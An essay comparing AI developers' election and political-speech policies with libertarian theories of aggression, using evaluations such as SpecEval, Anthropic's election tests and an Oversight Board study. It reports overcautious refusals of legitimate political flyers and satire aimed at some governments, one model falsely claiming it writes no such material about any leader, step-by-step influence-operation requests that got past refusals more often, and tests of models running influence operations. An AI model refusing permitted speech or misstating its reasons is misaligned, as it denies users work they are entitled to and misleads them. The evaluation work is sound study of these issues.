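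OpenAI sometimes takes a middle course between helping and refusing. According to an October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), a user who asks for an image of election interference, or one that may discourage voting, gets a cartoon-like picture instead of a realistic one. This leaves room for satire and makes people less likely to mistake the picture for a photograph.

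These rules matter more because OpenAI has dropped another check. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in its framework for the most serious dangers.

### Anthropic's limits on deception

Anthropic's earlier policy banned users from promoting any candidate, party, issue or position, including by asking for votes or donations. That came close to refusing all political persuasion. From September 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses because the old one had blocked legitimate political writing. The change permitted the speech against the mayor, which the earlier policy had forbidden.

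Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) summarises the current rules. Users may not run deceptive political campaigns, create fake digital content to influence political debate, commit voter fraud, interfere with voting systems or spread misleading information about how to vote. The company considers creating campaign content legitimate, and the summary does not forbid honest messages merely because there are many of them. The bribery story, the false polling date and the thousand invented citizens would all break the rules. The hospital claim probably would too, if it were part of a deceptive campaign.

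The stated purpose of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is to prevent real-world harm, so the policy isn't limited to violations of rights. Anthropic also publishes a constitution describing the values it wants its model, Claude, to have. It wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" with high standards of honesty, and it relies heavily on Claude's judgement. Lawfare quotes passages in which Anthropic asks Claude to preserve democratic institutions and resist "problematic concentrations of power". These are public goods that nobody owns, so Rothbard's theory doesn't cover them.

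Judgement can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but it makes refusals harder to predict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends explicit rules partly on the grounds that people can predict, criticise and revise them. It also says that making a model more intelligent doesn't settle which trade-offs between values it should make. OpenAI doesn't want its models to use the company's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey. Its rule against targeted persuasion already reflects such a view, but users can read the rule.

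### What Google, Meta and xAI have published

Google, Meta and xAI had published much less about AI and elections by June 2026, when Bernard compared the companies. Google pointed to its policies against deception in search and advertising and to its election rules for YouTube, but it didn't discuss how it stops its Gemini models from creating deceptive content. Its products add an invisible watermark that can help people identify AI-generated material. Meta's policy for its Llama models bans creating or promoting disinformation, but its election statement didn't describe any safeguards for those models. xAI, which makes the Grok models, had no clear election policy, and Bernard cites a newspaper report that its system would readily endorse candidates.

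xAI has no election policy, but its rules still prohibit more than aggression. According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), xAI says it aims to "maximize" users' control but, like Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, tells them not to break local laws. That instruction can conflict with the non-aggression principle. A law that jails people for insulting a king uses force against people who have invaded nobody's property, so for Rothbard the government is the aggressor.

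### Which reasons the principle could accept

The table compares the main reasons for refusing political requests with the libertarian theories of aggression.

| Reason | Example of a rule | Whether it counts as aggression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | OpenAI bans campaign messages in bulk | No, if they are honest and reach people by permitted means |
| Targeting | OpenAI bans manipulating the views of specific people or groups | No, because persuading a neighbour takes nothing from him |
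| Falsehood | Anthropic bans misleading information about voting | Only if the lie obtains property or brings about an invasion, though some libertarians add defamation |
| Hidden identity | OpenAI bans fake endorsements and comments | Only if it breaks a condition for using someone's property |
| Damage to civic processes | OpenAI bans election interference | No for lost trust or lost votes, but yes for breaking into a private firm's computers |

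Under the principle, most of these do not justify force, but a developer may adopt any of them as conditions for using its own computers. A user who then breaks those conditions may become an aggressor. Suppose a contractor promises not to create fake voters and then uses the system to create a thousand. On Kinsella's theory, he is arguably trespassing on the developer's servers, just as someone who creates fake accounts arguably trespasses on a platform's. The developer could have a claim against him even if he never posted anything.

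This gives a libertarian a reason to accept much of what the developers do. He can think OpenAI's limit on bulk emails is foolish and still say that a campaign must respect it or use another system.

### Checking models against the rules

Published rules describe how a developer wants its model to behave, but the model may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the *Model Spec* that its models don't yet follow the document fully. Training can lag behind changes to the rules or produce behavior the developers didn't intend, and it can't cover every situation.

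During the 2024 American election season, researchers at the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to produce personalised campaign adverts in about five minutes, although OpenAI's policy banned such adverts. OpenAI has since changed both its models and its rules, so the experiment doesn't show how the two compare today.

*SpecEval* (2025) made a more systematic comparison, testing 16 models from six developers against the developers' published rules and using AI models to judge the answers. When each developer's model was both subject and judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average against Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% against OpenAI's rules. GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. A judge from the same company may share the tested model's blind spots, so the scores are better evidence of whether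 a company's models agree with its rules than of whether they behave well.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported newer results for its own models, which it tested on 600 election-related prompts. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one.

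The models did worse in longer simulated conversations in which someone tried to build an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. The models are evidently less likely to refuse a user who begins with a harmless request and asks for the fake personas later than one who asks for everything at once.

Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation on their own. With safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview (a model offered to selected partners) completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic thinks both would still need substantial human direction. The company produced these figures itself and has an interest in good results, but it also reported weaker scores for influence operations, which makes it less likely that it chose only flattering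 tests.

### Two kinds of mistake

A model can make two kinds of mistake: refusing an honest request or helping with a deceptive one. Testers have to count them separately, because a combined score may not show which kind a model makes. On a test like Anthropic's, with equal numbers of harmful and legitimate prompts, a model that refused everything and a model that refused nothing would both score 50%.

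Suppose a developer receives 1,000 requests for political writing, 100 deceptive and 900 honest. It can apply a lenient, moderate or strict version of its rule. The refusal rates in this example are made up.

| | Lenient | Moderate | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of deceptive requests refused | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Share of honest requests refused | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| Deceptive texts written | 50 | 20 | 5 |
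| Honest requests refused | 9 | 36 | 180 |
| Correct responses out of 1,000 | 941 | 944 | 815 |

The lenient and moderate versions get almost the same number of responses right, but the lenient one writes two and a half times as many deceptive texts. Moving from lenient to moderate prevents 30 deceptive texts and blocks 27 more honest ones. Moving from moderate to strict prevents only another 15 deceptive texts and blocks another 144 honest ones, nearly ten for each deceptive text prevented. Under the strict version, about two-thirds of refusals go to honest users.

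The result also depends on how common deception is. If half of the 1,000 requests were deceptive, the moderate version would get 880 right and the strict version 875, so a tester would see little difference. If only ten were deceptive, switching from the moderate version to the strict one would block more than 100 additional honest requests for each additional deceptive one. If most real users are honest, a test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive requests can therefore make a strict rule look much better than it would be in practice.

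Testers also need to choose a standard for what counts as a mistake, because refusal rates can't show which standard is right. A model that declines to write 50,000 honest campaign emails is following OpenAI's rules, but it has wrongly refused under a rule that bans only deception. A model that writes the bribery story fails by both of these standards, though not by Rothbard's.

### Ten models and ten governments

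The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, looked for wrongful refusals. In March 2026, its researchers gave ten models from six developers the same seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which the Board calls restrictive, actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which it calls permissive, have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

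The researchers repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 responses. Two of the requests were for critical material: a flyer for a protest and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests about permissive jurisdictions and 34% about restrictive ones. The Oversight Board reported large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
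| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 (which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4) wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It refused all five against each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. Some refusals included the false statement that it didn't write such material about any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although the requests came from Australia. The Board warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

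The pattern has exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Turkey's president. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions, although Taiwan protects free speech well. If the models were simply copying each place's speech laws, they should refuse requests about Taiwan about as often as requests about Japan.

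The refusals also do not show that the models sympathise with repressive governments. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no opinion, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones. They were also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, but they often cited the danger to protesters. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a government or leader in the restrictive group.

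A worried friend might give a protester in Bangkok similar advice. But the researchers had asked only for a flyer, not whether it was safe to protest, and a protester can judge that risk for herself. A model could have addressed the risk by writing the flyer and adding a warning about the law.

The remaining requests were for an argument that violence against a leader or institution was justified, and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. The models refused 94% of these for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. Here they were far stricter than Rothbard, who would let anyone write either text. The argument might be permissible even under the tests of responsibility that rule out the posts against election workers, since an abstract case for violence doesn't urge a particular crowd to attack a particular person. Rothbard might even regard force against a government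 that jails its critics as self-defence.

The findings are limited because the researchers hand-picked the ten jurisdictions, tested only in English, and reached the models through cloud services instead of the apps most people use. They also counted evasive answers as refusals, including satirical poems with no criticism in them, which seems reasonable because the user didn't get what she asked for. The figures may not hold for models newer than those the Board tested, since developers update models often and Anthropic was already testing newer ones in April.

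### What the refusals mean for a rule against aggression

The Board's findings support the libertarian worry about giving AI companies discretion over speech. A flyer that criticises a king invades nobody's property, so a system that refused only to help with aggression would write it. If products built on these models refuse to write it for users around the world, a law that Thailand can enforce only within its borders has some effect in Australia too. The effect is hard to notice because a user who asks for one flyer doesn't see whether the model would have written the same flyer about a different king.

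But the findings don't show that a rule against only aggression would be best. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests for critical material in both groups, so a model can treat governments evenly without being permissive. A developer could also let its models criticise every government but have them refuse to invent bribes or polling dates. The Board didn't ask the models to invent facts about anyone, so its study doesn't show whether the models that wrote every flyer would also have written the bribery story.

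Changing the written rule might not solve the problem. None of the published rules on political content described above requires a model to protect the king of Thailand while letting it mock the king of England. The Board couldn't determine the cause of this difference, which might be training data, deliberate restrictions, the methods developers use to make models behave well, or a mixture. If the cause is training data, a model might still refuse the flyer after its developer adopted the non-aggression principle.

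A more direct remedy is to test models with matched requests that differ only in the government they name, and to correct any unexplained difference in the responses. The Board also wants companies to tell users when a law, company policy or government pressure has affected an answer. OpenAI already promises something similar when a local law requires its models to omit information. A libertarian could support both measures without thinking that the developer has a duty to write a flyer for anyone.

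### What a single request doesn't show

OpenAI notes that a model can rely only on the current interaction, which rarely shows what the user intends or how the answer will be used. This is a problem for almost any refusal rule, including a ban on fraud or lies.

When Anthropic asked its models more than 600 questions about the American midterm elections, Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. A model that searches can easily check some facts, such as a polling date, against an official notice. Searching is much less useful for the bribery story, because neither a reporter's genuine scoop nor a user's invented bribes would have been published before.

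Hidden authorship is harder to detect. A contractor who asks for a thousand invented citizens at once reveals what he is doing, but he can split the job between several accounts. He could also invent the names with one company's system and write the opinions with another's. OpenAI has found that people who misuse its models typically combine them with websites and social media accounts, and rarely use only one platform. Even if a developer could see everything its own users did, it would often see only part of an operation.

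A model has no way to check how its text is used later. The challenger's speech has the same words whether she reads it aloud or pastes it into 50,000 emails, but only the emails break OpenAI's rule. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. For instance, they should tell a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods, even though a thief could ask the same question. The company treats the thief's question as misuse by a person, and it can take action against his account.

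Developers therefore also look for patterns across many requests, which can reveal the contractor's thousand citizens when no single request would. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to flag possible violations and a team of investigators to disrupt coordinated abuse. OpenAI may restrict or close the accounts of users it catches.

It also means that a company examines what people write about politics. Someone who wants a flyer against a government that jails its critics may have more to fear from a record of her request than from a refusal. A developer could reduce that risk by looking for signs of bulk production, such as hundreds of similar posts under different names, and by quickly deleting the records of ordinary political requests.
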